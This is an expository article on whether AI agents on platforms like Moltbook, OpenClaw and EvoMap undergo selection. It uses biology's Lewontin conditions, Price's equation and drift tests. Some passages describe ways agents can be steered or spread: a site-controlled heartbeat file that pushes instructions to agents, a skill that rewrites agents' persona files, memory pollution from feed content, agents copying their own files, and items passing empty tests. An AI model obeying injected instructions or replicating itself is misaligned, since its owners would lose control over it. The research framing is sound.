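# Selection Among Autonomous AI Agents on Shared Platforms

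## AI agents, shared platforms and what selection means

An AI agent is a language model run in a program that lets it act repeatedly with little human direction. Besides answering messages as a chatbot does, an agent can start work on a timer, read web pages, send messages, run commands on its owner's computer and return to a task later. Since early 2026, people have sent large numbers of agents to shared platforms, which are websites and markets where agents with different owners interact under one set of rules. The platform researchers have studied most closely is Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents are supposed to post.

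On a platform like this, some agents gather followers and stay active for months, while others post twice and stop. Owners abandon some agents and can copy others, so a configuration that works on one machine may be running on ten the next day. Biologists call it selection when a population changes because variants with some inherited trait are kept or copied more than others. Over many rounds of copying, selection can build up traits that nobody designed. In a population of agents under selection, the traits that get agents kept or copied would become more common, and these may not be the traits that the owners or the platform wanted. The argument that natural selection will shape AI systems has circulated since at least 2023. But a population of agents can also change for several other reasons, and most of them look alike from outside.

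### The parts of an agent

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under another name. An agent's owner installs it on a computer, where it keeps running in the background. OpenClaw sends text to an external language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or the Chinese DeepSeek, and carries out the actions the model returns.

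An agent therefore has a model, a surrounding program, instruction files and a memory. The model supplies the language and most of the reasoning, and thousands of agents may share the same one. The program connects the model to tools and messaging services and controls when it runs. Agents on the same model behave differently mostly because of their instruction files, which are ordinary text. OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent workspace* lists them: AGENTS.md holds operating rules, SOUL.md the persona, tone and boundaries, IDENTITY.md the name and emoji, and USER.md the owner's preferences. The program loads AGENTS.md and SOUL.md at the start of every session, so the agent keeps the same character even though the model has no memory of earlier sessions.

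OpenClaw also stores an agent's memory as text, in a dated log for each day and an optional file called MEMORY.md for lasting facts and decisions. These files are in the same folder as the instruction files. To move an agent to a new machine, the owner clones the folder, changes one path in the configuration and checks that the program has found it. The cloned agent has the original's character and notes, but it lacks the transcripts of past sessions unless the owner copies them separately, because they are stored elsewhere.

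### How an agent takes part in Moltbook

An agent joins Moltbook by installing a skill, a text file of instructions for a particular activity. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that a single request to Moltbook's server then registered the account, and a human verified it by email and with a post on X. The skill file also contained an instruction to add Moltbook to HEARTBEAT.md, a checklist on the owner's machine.

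The heartbeat is the timer that wakes an agent. According to OpenClaw's mid-2026 documentation, the program sent the model a standard prompt every 30 minutes by default, instructing it to read HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a fixed acknowledgement, which the program discarded. If HEARTBEAT.md included Moltbook, the agent checked when it had last visited. If enough time had passed, it fetched another file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and followed the instructions there to read the feed and perhaps comment or post. The required interval between visits changed during the first weeks. The programmer Simon Willison quoted a version of the skill file that set it at four hours or more, while the version in *Form Without Function* sets it at 30 minutes.

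The two checklists have nearly the same name, but the agent's owner controls HEARTBEAT.md and Moltbook controls heartbeat.md. Moltbook can therefore give every visiting agent new instructions by editing one file. Willison saw this as a security hole, since whoever ran or broke into the site could do the same.

Owners' settings also affected what their agents did on the platform. The default heartbeat interval was an hour instead of 30 minutes for owners who connected to Anthropic's models with an account login or token. To help owners save money, OpenClaw suggested a cheaper model for heartbeat runs and offered a "light context" option that loaded HEARTBEAT.md but not SOUL.md or the other instruction files. Two agents with identical personality files could therefore post at different rates and in different voices because their owners had made different choices about cost.

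OpenClaw has since retired this mechanism. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, scheduled checks are now ordinary automation jobs, each with its own timetable and prompt, and the program no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. A new installation still gets one "proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider sets another interval. The Moltbook data that researchers collected in the first half of 2026 come from the older loop.

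### Moltbook's history and size

Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. Its layout follows Reddit's. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, and other agents comment, reply and vote posts up or down. Each account has a karma score, a running total of the approval it has received. Humans may read but are not supposed to post, though it is disputed how much of the content they steer. Meta bought the site on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. The site was still running in late 2026.

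Estimates of its population vary about a hundredfold, depending on what one counts. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, reported over 2.6 million registered agents on 12 February, two weeks after launch. By 6 June the site's own counter showed 2,895,874, of which 206,839 were "human-verified". Registering took one request, so the larger number is a poor measure of how many agents were ever active. Wiz, a security firm that found the site's database exposed in February, counted 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents the site had then.

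Far fewer accounts have posted anything. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, collected 13.5 million posts and comments made by 181,585 agents between the site's opening and 15 June. Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, last revised in October, found about 185,000 active agents, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Lai and colleagues then narrowed their set to agents on a regular schedule, which they defined as accounts at least 15 days old with ten or more regularly spaced posts or comments and no more than one gap longer than a week. That left 30,076 agents, or roughly one registered account in a hundred.

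The choice of which accounts to count as the population affects what researchers can learn about selection. If they count all registered accounts, they will find that over nine in ten failed at once. Starting from the 30,076 regulars instead excludes most of the failures, and with them most of the evidence about why agents fail.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the American evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions a population must meet to evolve by natural selection: its members must vary in some trait, offspring must resemble their parents in that trait, and variants must leave different numbers of offspring. These conditions don't refer to genes or life, so they can be applied to AI agents. For agents, "offspring" means copies or continued instances, and a variant's fitness is the number of these it leaves in the next period. Three invented pairs of agents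 illustrate what each condition requires.

Finch and Heron run on the same model, but Finch's SOUL.md specifies two-sentence replies and Heron's specifies long essays, and they post accordingly. This is the kind of variation Lewontin's argument requires. If both owners had left the default file in place, the two agents would still write different things on different days, because a model's output is partly random, but they would have no lasting difference that a copy could inherit.

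Whether a clone inherits an agent's habit depends on where the habit comes from. Otter and Badger are both quarrelsome agents. Otter's owner wrote the quarrelsomeness into SOUL.md, so when a friend clones the folder, the new agent quarrels too. Badger quarrels only because its session history still contains a long argument from the previous evening. Cloning Badger's folder does not copy that history, so the clone is polite. An observer who saw only the two agents' posts could not have told which one's quarrelsomeness would be inherited.

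Propagation is unequal when some variants leave more copies than others. Suppose Wren posts short technical tips, and five people ask for its files and set up their own agents. Crow posts gossip. Nobody copies it, and its owner gets bored and switches it off. Wren's variant now has six instances, including Wren, and Crow's has none. This counts as selection only if the difference in what they post caused the difference in numbers. If Crow had stopped because its owner's laptop broke, the numbers would be the same, but the cause would be drift, meaning chance in which agents survive or are copied. Unequal success alone is weak evidence of selection. Garcia found that activity and popularity on Moltbook follow the same lopsided distributions as in human online communities, where a few members account for much of what happens, and a population can show that pattern without any inherited trait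 causing it.

Together, these conditions produce a change that compounds. Suppose 50 agents write short replies and 50 write long ones, copies keep their parent's style, and each month a short-reply agent leaves 1.2 instances on average and a long-reply agent 0.8. After one month there are 60 short-reply agents and 40 long-reply agents. After two months there are 72 and 32, and after three about 86 and 26, so the share of short-reply agents has risen from 50% to 77%. Without inheritance, if a coin toss decided each copy's style, short-reply agents would still leave more copies each month, but each new generation would be split about evenly between the two styles.

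Without copying, only sorting remains, which is unequal survival among the agents that were there at the start. Long-reply agents would drop out, and short-reply agents would make up a growing share of a shrinking population. Sorting can change an average a good deal, but it cannot build up anything new, because no survivor produces a slightly altered version of itself that could do better still. Some of what looks like evolution on a young platform may be only sorting, as some of the first curious owners leave.

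### Changes that only look like selection

Agents learn, in a limited sense. Suppose an agent records in its memory file that posts ending in a question get more replies, and then starts ending its posts that way. If a thousand agents do this in the same month, the average post on the platform changes, though nobody has copied or removed an agent. On Moltbook, the text did change partly within individual agents. Lai and colleagues found that the output of individual agents they followed became less varied over the weeks, and also slightly more alike between agents. The replacement of some agents by others cannot explain narrowing within an agent that is still there. Learning and inheritance are harder to separate in agents than in animals, however. Puppies do not inherit the tricks their parents have learned, but when someone clones an agent's folder, the habits written in its memory file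 are copied too.

People whose agents stayed inventive told Lai and colleagues in interviews that they noticed when the output had become repetitive and gave the agent new material. When one owner rewrites one file, that is design. It supplies variation that selection can act on, but selection begins only if the rewritten version then spreads further than its rivals because of the change.

The largest sudden changes in agents' behavior come from model developers and platforms. When a developer replaces a model with a new version, every agent set to use the latest one changes on the same day, regardless of its karma or the contents of its files. A platform can do the same by changing the checklist its agents follow. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that after 1 March, Moltbook redesigned its checklist, heartbeat.md, and the daily volume of posts fell by half. A chart of posts per day would show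 the agents posting less within days, but not that the cause was a change in their instructions.

### The questions in order

Judging whether selection is at work among agents requires answering five questions in order, because each answer depends on the ones before it.

1. What is copied? It could be a whole folder, a single skill file, a turn of phrase that one agent picks up from another, or the choice of a model. Each has its own parents and offspring and so its own fitness, and a trait may spread at one of these levels while it dies out at another.

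2. Is the change more than chance? When few agents leave copies, luck alone can carry a trait a long way. Copying errors that tend in one direction can do it too, without any advantage to the trait.

3. Are the agents acting for themselves? Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, count an agent as autonomous if it remains the main place where decisions are made, even when a user sets the goal. They give the trading algorithms on financial exchanges as a case that fails. Those programs interact in great numbers but execute fixed strategies, so that any society there is one of trading firms. If owners dictate what their Moltbook agents post, then success on the platform is a fact about the owners.

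4. What favours the winners? Votes and comments are one candidate. Others are a record of good conduct, and success in coordinating with or imitating other agents. On Moltbook the connection has to be indirect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no reward or token for taking part, and no step in the loop they describe makes a copy of an agent with high karma. If approval leads to copies there, it does so because people see the approval and act on it.

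5. Who controls copying? With the OpenClaw set-up above, a person normally clones the folder, pays for the model and can switch the agent off. As long as that holds, selection among agents resembles the breeding of dogs, and the breeders can change their minds. It would be a different process if agents could copy themselves and pay their own way, because then the environment would decide which of them multiplied.

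## Deciding what is copied and inherited

Suppose a platform has 100 active agents at the start of a month and 80 at the end, and no new ones have joined. Ten agents had a skill for summarizing long threads at the start, and 40 have it at the end. A researcher counting accounts will find that a fifth of the population dropped out and nothing reproduced, while one counting installed skills will find that one variant quadrupled. Both counts are right, but only the second describes a population that could evolve. A researcher must therefore first name the unit, meaning the thing whose copies will be counted. For AI agents there are at least five candidates.

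| Unit | What counts as a copy | What varies | How faithful | What counts as death | Where the record is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Nothing: each account registers afresh | Name, karma, posting history | Not applicable | Long silence or deletion | The platform's log of posts |
| Instruction files | A cloned folder or copied SOUL.md | Persona, rules, saved habits | Exact, until someone edits the copy | No agent loads the text any more | Owners' machines, rarely public |
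| Skill | An installation on another machine | Instructions, scripts, version | Exact within a version | No agent has it installed | Registry identifiers, versions, file hashes |
| Post template or idea | A new post that reuses it | Wording, topic, format | Usually loose | Nobody reuses it | Dated posts, compared for similarity |
| Model lineage | A successor trained from it | Weights, data, training method | Partial | Retirement without a successor | Release notes and version names |

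### Accounts, files, skills and templates

A Moltbook account can last for months, but it has no offspring. Willison recorded that a new account begins when a person sends an agent the link to Moltbook's skill file. If an owner clones a popular agent's folder and registers the clone, the sign-up does not connect the new account to the original. The owner can also replace the model and rewrite SOUL.md while the account keeps its name and karma. Account data can show sorting, but evidence of selection has to come from something the agents behind the accounts copy.

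Instruction files are a better candidate, because a copied text file is identical to the original. They can even move to a different program. Nous Research, which makes an agent program called Hermes, distributes a tool that imports an OpenClaw agent's SOUL.md and skills and converts its memory files into Hermes's format. A person usually starts the copying, though agents can also replicate by copying their own personality files. But these files are on private machines, so a researcher who sees only posts cannot tell which agents share an ancestor.

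Skills are much easier to trace. ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills, gives each listing a stable identifier and lists its versions and files, with a hash for each file (a short code computed from the contents, which changes if the file does). *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) uses these records to follow the registry's growth from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June. That growth counts new skills, not copies of existing ones. Downloads are a closer measure of copying, and the top tenth of skills had 47% of all downloads, but a download does not show that anyone kept using the skill.

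Deaths are even harder to count. Xiong and Zhang checked which June listings were still visible on 14 July, and whether seven simple features, including downloads, stars and number of versions, were associated with staying visible. None of the associations held up among listings created before late March, and the one with downloads reversed. They also warn against treating continued visibility as survival. A skill may still be running on many machines after it disappears from the registry, and a listed skill may have no users. Their June crawl also overwrote most of their March records, so they had to reconstruct the earlier population from creation dates and an archive.

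An exact copy of a skill's text may still behave differently from the original. Xiong and Zhang point out that the same skill can have different powers on different machines, because the host program controls which tools it may use.

Copied post templates and ideas are hard to recognize. Some templates have to be reproduced almost exactly to work, such as the fixed-format posts agents use to mint crypto tokens. Most are looser, and two agents may produce similar posts because one copied the other, or because both run on the same model and follow the same checklist. Dates help a little, since a copy must come after its original, but they cannot rule out a common cause.

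### Models as lineages

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats the whole trained model as the organism. Training a single model counts as its development, however much the model changes. A finished model reproduces when a developer fine-tunes it, trains another model to imitate it (distillation), or builds the next generation from it. Changes in architecture, data or feedback training count as mutations, and the spread of techniques between laboratories counts as horizontal transfer, the biological term for what happens when bacteria exchange genes.

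According to Dalla Riva, such a population would be Darwinian if descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, lineages differ in which distinctions about the world their outputs preserve, and models that do better in use are more likely to become parents. Success must be judged on the whole model across its tasks. If, in addition, a model's fitness does not depend on which rivals are present and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, the standard equations of population genetics apply, and selection on average favors models that miss fewer of the distinctions their tasks require.

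Dalla Riva tested this on populations of very small language models trained on translations of three books, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Selection lowered the average error weakly but persistently over generations. Dalla Riva does not claim that commercial models meet the assumptions, which would fail if tasks changed quickly or developers changed their goals.

The model lineage is a poor unit for studying selection on one platform because developers and their customers across the whole market decide whether it spreads or disappears. The share of Moltbook agents that run on a given model could double after a price cut, regardless of how those agents fared on Moltbook.

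### A script that edits the personality file

The units can also affect one another. In Moltbook's first days, a mock religion called Crustafarianism appeared, with a website named the Church of Molt. An agent joins by running a script, which ClawHub distributes as a skill, *Church of Molt* by the user molteper. According to *Church of Molt* (2026), ClawHub's 10 May security review of the skill, the script sends the agent's name and a first verse to the church's server. It then appends the church's tenets to SOUL.md, creating the file if there is none, and writes a note in the agent's memory folder.

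The tenets are then part of the agent's standing instructions, and anyone who clones the folder copies them too. ClawHub warned that future sessions might adopt the Church of Molt identity even if the owner had not meant it to last. Removing the skill is not enough to undo this, so the review advises owners who change their minds to delete the added section and the memory note as well.

The religion has also varied as it spread. The tenets that circulated in the first days included "The Soul is Mutable" and "The Heartbeat is Prayer". Version 1.1.6 of molteper's skill has neither, though it keeps "Memory is Sacred" and "Serve Without Subservience". A related listing, ClawHub's *Crustafarianism*, has the newer tenets but passes them on differently. Molteper's script adds the religion to what a clone would inherit. The *Crustafarianism* script never writes to SOUL.md, and it saves the tenets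 in a separate file only if the owner turns on that option. By default, it leaves the agent with little more than a login key.

The second script also accepts a referral code, which a new member can use to credit the agent that invited it. If members used the codes, the church's server would hold something close to a family tree, and such a record is rare for the spread of ideas. The listing includes an instruction that agents not pass on the install command without their owners' approval, so a person is supposed to authorize it each time.

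It is unclear how widely the tenets spread to agents' files. molteper's listing showed about 2,700 downloads and a claim of more than 500 members, but these figures don't measure how many SOUL.md files still contain the tenets or whether the agents that load them behave differently.

### EvoMap, a platform built for inheritance

The company AutoGame Limited designed its platform EvoMap for inheritance, which is at most a side effect on Moltbook. Agents on EvoMap publish solutions for other agents to use. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of record. A Gene is a strategy for a class of problems, with the conditions that trigger it, the limits it must stay within and the tests a solution must pass. A Capsule is a concrete solution produced under a Gene. An EvolutionEvent links a Capsule to its parent Genes and logs what changed. For example, a Gene for timeout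 errors might direct the agent to inspect certain calls and require the project's tests to pass, and the Capsule would contain the patch that worked.

An agent with a new problem searches its own store first and then EvoMap's central hub. If it finds nothing suitable, it generates a solution, tests it locally and can publish the result. Agents inherit only text. According to *Evolver* (2026), the program that agents run to take part adds guidance to their working context and leaves the model's weights unchanged. This lets a strategy pass between model families. *LongWoF-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a Gene from a Claude Opus run that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview or MiniMax M3 can use. The receiving agent gets the task and the Gene but not the first agent's record of trial and error.

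In principle, EvoMap also keeps the records needed to study selection. According to EvoMap's *What is GEP?*, each item's identifier is a hash of its content, so identical solutions get the same identifier whoever publishes them. However, the sample code on the same page includes the publisher's name in the hashed text, which would give identical solutions from different publishers different identifiers. A hash can identify exact copies, but it can't show which item came from which, because changing one character produces an unrelated identifier. Tracing descent requires a separate pointer from child to parent, which the formal description of a Capsule in *From Procedural Skills to Strategy Genes* (2026) includes. In practice, Ye and colleagues collected 792,481 Capsules from February and March 2026 but only 95 EvolutionEvents, which record ancestry. That is about one for every 8,300 Capsules.

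EvoMap states that feedback from use "drives natural selection". Its ranking score weights intrinsic quality at 35%, usage at 30%, social signals at 20% and freshness at 15%. According to EvoMap's *Genome Evolution Protocol (GEP)*, low-quality items decay while better ones get promoted. But Ye and colleagues found that agents never fetched 98% of the items, so there was almost no usage data to distinguish them. Where several similar items existed, the ones agents fetched were mostly among the oldest. Being first may have been an advantage, though older items had also had longer to be found.

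EvoMap's rules rewarded publishing more directly than usefulness. Agents earned credits once an item passed the promotion threshold, whether or not anyone used it, and the intrinsic part of the score relied on what publishers reported about their own work. More than 84% of approved items had passed tests that checked nothing, such as a command that only prints a line. EvoMap clearly has variation and copying, but there is much less evidence that better solutions are copied more because they are better.

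### How the mode of inheritance changes the speed

EvoMap's agents pass on what they have worked out, which animals cannot do through their genes. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculated how much faster this could make a population adapt. In their model, each individual chooses between two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation, and only the individuals that chose it leave offspring. All members of a lineage choose the first action with the same probability, f. If that action succeeds with probability p, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. A lineage that always made the same choice would die out the first time the other action succeeded.

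Lo and Zhao measure how badly a lineage fits its environment by the growth it loses, which they call growth regret:

regret = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Then the environment changes, and p jumps to a new value. A small part of the population already has the behavior that is now best, while the rest keeps the old behavior. Under Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behavior, so the population improves only as the better-adapted lineage outgrows the other. Under Lamarckian evolution, the badly adapted lineage also learns, and its offspring inherit what it learned. In each generation it closes a fixed fraction λ of the gap to the best behavior. Under agent-directed evolution, that lineage first generates several variants of itself, keeps the one an evaluator rates best, and then learns as before.

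Let Δ be the regret of the old behavior just after the change. The main result is that if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), agent-directed evolution has the fastest long-run rate of adaptation, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian evolution. In Lo and Zhao's example, p moves from 0.4 to 0.6, one individual in 10,000 starts with the right behavior, and learning closes 10% of the gap per generation. To cut regret to 1% of its starting value, the Darwinian population needs about 145 generations and the Lamarckian one needs 22. The agent-directed population needs 6.2, even if it tries just one variant each time.

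In this example, the condition on λ requires that learning close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. At 5%, Lo and Zhao's formulas give the Lamarckian population a slower long-run rate than the Darwinian one, because learning makes the two lineages more alike and so weakens selection between them.

All three modes could occur among agents. A SOUL.md that people copy without editing fits the Darwinian case. A cloned folder whose memory file contains learned habits is Lamarckian, and an EvoMap agent that tries several fixes and publishes the best comes close to agent-directed evolution. However, the result measures change per generation, and a generation may last a day for a skill and a year for a model, so it does not show which unit changes faster in calendar time.

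The agent-directed case also assumes that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator's target is the best behavior. In a further theorem, Lo and Zhao give the evaluator the wrong target. The searching lineage then converges on that target, and generating more variants only speeds this up. The population can still recover, because the lineage that kept the right behavior eventually outgrows the searching one, but this is very slow when the wrong target is close to the right one. EvoMap appears to have an evaluator with the wrong target, since it relies on self-reported quality.

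### Whether agents without lasting memory inherit anything

Inheritance through other agents' posts on Moltbook is much less obvious than inheritance through files and skills, where someone can point to the copied text. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments from the site's first weeks and examines the full configuration of one OpenClaw agent. Each time that agent ran, the program gave the model about 25,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions, tool descriptions and files before any post. A post of typical length added less than 1% to this. Posts the agent read in the feed influenced its next reply, but the program did not automatically save them to memory.

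Dube and colleagues conclude that much of what other researchers took for peer learning is a reaction to the agent's immediate input. Agents that read the same feed will sound alike, even if none has learned from another. If so, there are no lasting changes in the agents for selection to accumulate.

Their paper also contains the best reply. The agents constantly read and rewrite a shared stream of posts, which Dube and colleagues compare to a "distributed external memory". Suppose one agent writes a post as a numbered confession. A second agent reads it, writes its own numbered confession with a joke at the end, and forgets both. A third reads the second post and copies the format, including the joke. The format has been copied twice and a variation passed on, though no agent remembered anything. The unit of inheritance here is the post, which Moltbook's database carries from one agent to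 the next. So even if the objection is right about agents, there can still be inheritance among posts. However, Dube and colleagues do not trace a particular change as it passes from post to post.

Some agents can themselves carry what they read in a post into later sessions, so the claim that agents keep nothing from the feed is also too strong. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents on a private replica of Moltbook. Material the agents read during heartbeat runs could enter their long-term memory through routine saving and then influence later sessions. The study used a version of OpenClaw from late January, and Dube and colleagues inspected one from early February, so neither result necessarily holds for every agent.

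Dube and colleagues suggest giving agents permanent storage for what they read, then checking whether particular encounters lead to lasting changes in behavior. That would test memory inside the agent. To test whether the platform's text also passes on traits, a researcher could plant posts containing a made-up word in two spellings and show them to some agents but not to others with the same model and instructions. If agents only react to what they see, the word should appear in replies to the planted posts and disappear once the researcher hides those posts. If agents inherit the word through posts, those that never saw the originals should pick it up from copies, and each spelling should persist mainly in posts descended from ones that used it. The researcher could then clear some agents' memory files and hide all posts containing the word from other agents. If the agents with cleared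 memories continue to use the word, they are getting it from posts. If the agents that can no longer see it in the feed continue to use it, they have kept it themselves.

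## Measuring selection and separating it from chance

Once a researcher has chosen a unit and can trace copies to their parents, the next step is to work out how much of a change in the population comes from unequal copying. Biologists do this with an equation that the American scientist George Price published in the early 1970s:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the value of a trait in one agent, and z̄ is its average over the population. The trait can be a quantity, such as the length of an agent's posts, or it can be 1 for agents that have a certain instruction and 0 for the rest, which makes z̄ the share of agents with the instruction. Δz̄ is the change in z̄ from one period to the next, and Δz is the difference between an agent's trait and the average trait of its descendants. An agent's fitness is w, and w̄ is the average fitness. E means an average over all agents in the starting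 population. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of wz minus w̄z̄. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies.

In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) calls the covariance part of the equation the selection term and the rest the transmission term, which covers every systematic difference between parents and offspring. In *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, Duthie and Luque (2025) define fitness as births minus deaths plus one, so survival counts as well as copying. An agent that is cloned once and keeps running has a fitness of 2, while one that is switched off before being cloned has a fitness of 0. Price's equation can also describe non-biological descent. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) applies it to simulated agents that acquire traits by imitation as well as by birth.

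### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 20 agents, 10 have an instruction to keep answers short (z = 1) and 10 do not (z = 0), so the share with the instruction is 0.50. Over a month, all ten agents with the instruction keep running and people clone five of them once each, which leaves 15 instances and an average fitness of 1.5. Of the ten agents without it, five keep running and owners switch off the other five, so their average fitness is 0.5. Average fitness over all 20 original agents is 1.

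The average of w times z is 15/20, or 0.75. Subtracting 1 × 0.50 leaves a selection term of +0.25. With perfect copying, the share would rise to 0.75.

Now suppose that 3 of the carriers' 15 descendants lose the instruction because their owners edit the file. The carriers' descendants then average 0.8 instead of 1, so Δz is −0.2 for carriers and 0 for the others. The transmission term is 10 × 1.5 × (−0.2)/20, or −0.15. The two terms add up to a rise of 0.10, from 0.50 to 0.60. This matches a direct count, as 12 of the 20 agents now have the instruction.

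The transmission term also includes changes in agents that keep running, because the equation treats this month's agent as the descendant of last month's. If z were answer length and a new model shortened every agent's answers by the same amount, the whole effect would be in the transmission term.

If the fitnesses and losses stayed the same, the share would rise to about 0.65 the next month and eventually level off at 0.70. At that point selection would add 0.175 a month and editing would remove the same amount, so a researcher who plotted only the share would see a flat line even though selection was as strong as before.

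The equation cannot forecast any of this by itself, because next month's fitnesses may not resemble this month's. Some critics consider it empty for that reason. Gardner recounts that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer explaining that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know. For a researcher studying agents, the equation is useful as bookkeeping. It requires measuring copying separately from change between parent and copy, whereas a chart of the trait's share combines the two.

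### How far chance can move a trait

If w is the number of copies that agents happened to leave, the covariance includes luck, so researchers cannot tell from a selection term of +0.25 why the carriers left more copies. Gardner therefore recommends defining fitness as the expected number of copies an agent would leave, averaged over possible outcomes. Nobody can observe that number directly, so researchers have to ask how large a change chance alone would produce.

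Suppose the short-answer instruction has no effect, and each of next month's 20 agents is a copy of one drawn at random from this month's 20. If half of this month's agents carry the instruction, the number of carriers next month varies like the number of heads in 20 coin tosses. For a share p in a population of N, the standard deviation of the change in one generation is √(p(1 − p)/N). With p = 0.5 and N = 20, that is √(0.25/20), or about 0.11. The share would reach 0.60 or more in about a quarter of such months, so the rise in the worked example is not enough to show that the instruction has an effect.

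In a population of 2,000 the standard deviation is 0.011, so chance would almost never produce a rise of 0.10. But the size of chance changes depends on how many agents leave copies, which may be far fewer than the number registered. If 100 of 1,000 agents leave ten copies each and the rest leave none, the share moves by about 0.05 in a typical generation, three times as much as the formula gives for N = 1,000. Biologists use the term "effective population size" for the smaller number that would produce the same drift. On a platform where people clone a few famous agents and ignore the others, this number could be very small.

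### More generations and repeated runs

Drift also adds up over time. After ten generations, the share in the 20-agent population has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so drift alone could easily produce a rise from 0.50 to 0.80. Longer records help reveal selection in a constant direction, because drift is as likely to reverse as to continue.

Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, turned this into the frequency increment test. It rescales each change in a trait's share by the amount of drift to expect at that point:

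Y = (new share − old share) / √(2 × old share × (1 − old share) × time elapsed)

Under drift alone, the Y values average zero. A t-test, which compares an average with the scatter around it, indicates whether the observed average is too far from zero for drift alone to be a likely explanation. The test needs at least three time points because two give only a single change, and a large change may result from either strong selection or drift in a small population.

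On two invented platforms, a trait rises from 50% to 75% of agents in five months. The monthly shares are 50, 55, 61, 66, 70 and 75% on the first platform, and 50, 65, 55, 75, 60 and 75% on the second. With five monthly changes, the t-statistic must exceed about 2.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level. It is about 17 for the steady rise and 0.6 for the jagged one, so drift could easily explain the jagged rise.

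The result of a test for selection can depend on how the researcher divides up time. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, reran an earlier study that had found selection in six of 36 English verbs with competing past tenses, such as "sneaked" and "snuck". They grouped the same two centuries of text into periods in 13 different ways. With most groupings they still found selection in about five verbs, but often not the same ones. Only four verbs showed selection under most groupings, and about ten never came close to showing it. Posts by agents have no natural generations, so the same problem arises. A researcher who can choose between hours, days and weeks after seeing the data can often find a grouping that shows selection, so it is safer to fix the interval in advance and report whether other intervals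 give the same result.

Repeated runs are better evidence than a longer record of one population. In ten independent runs of 20 agents, the average change has a standard deviation of about 0.035 under drift, so an average rise of 0.10 would be nearly three standard deviations from zero. *Adaptation of Drosophila to a novel laboratory environment reveals temporally heterogeneous trajectories* compared replicate fruit fly populations with simulated drift and found almost 5,000 gene variants that had changed strongly and in the same direction after 15 generations. Each run counts as one observation, however many agents it contains, because agents descended from the same few founders resemble one another.

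A live platform runs only once, and its subforums are poor substitutes for separate runs when the same agents and owners move between them. Researchers can still simulate how much change to expect from drift, meaning chance alone. *Genomic bases of short-term evolution in wild barn owls* did this for a wild population, setting the population size to the number of birds, 400. A variant of one color gene had increased more than it did in the simulations, while the decline of another variant was within the simulated range. The result for the color gene held with population sizes of 1,000 and 10,000, but larger populations drift less, so a size below 400 would be a harder test. For agents too, the cautious choice is the smallest plausible effective population, not the number of accounts.

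Even under real selection, results from a single generation are noisy. In the experiment with small language models described earlier, Dalla Riva knew each model's fitness and could calculate how much the results should vary by chance. The change fell within the 95% range around its expected value in 96% of generations, so the weak trend toward lower error was visible only in the running total.

### Sorting and cumulative selection

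A population can pass all these tests even if it is only undergoing sorting. Suppose 50 agents write short posts and 50 write long ones, nobody clones any of them, and each month 10% of the short-posters and 30% of the long-posters drop out. After three months, about 54 agents remain, and the share of short-posters has risen from 50% to 68%. The covariance is positive every month because survival counts toward fitness, so the Price equation gives the same kind of result for sorting as for selection with copying.

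To separate pure sorting from cumulative selection, a researcher can divide fitness into new copies and continued instances and calculate a trait's covariance with each. Under pure sorting, the covariance with new copies is zero, and no agent has a trait outside the initial range. Under cumulative selection, later variants go beyond that range and descend from earlier variants that also did well.

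*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) argues that complex adaptations can accumulate even in something that never reproduces, provided that it keeps varying and retains the variations that help it persist. An owner who tries one change to SOUL.md every week and keeps only those that improve the agent's reception could build up an elaborate persona. A record kept by account would show one long-lived agent with no offspring. If the unit is instead the version of the file, each retained version is the parent of the next, and the process is ordinary selection by a human breeder. So the absence of clones rules out cumulative adaptation only among agents whose files stay the same.

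### Mutation bias

The frequency increment test can reject drift, but it cannot establish selection, because biased copying also moves a trait steadily in one direction. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the previous generation. Songs became simpler and more repetitive in all three versions, along almost identical curves. In the first, learners preferred teachers with simple songs, which is selection. In the second, they chose teachers at random, but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, learners preferred teachers with complicated songs, so selection favored complexity, but their simplifying errors were larger.

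Nettle argues that such bias matters more in culture than in genetics. Cells copy DNA without regard to its content, while people reconstruct what they have heard and tend to err in the same directions. Experiments in which people pass a story along a chain support this. Each person has exactly one successor, so there is no selection, but the stories still change in consistent ways.

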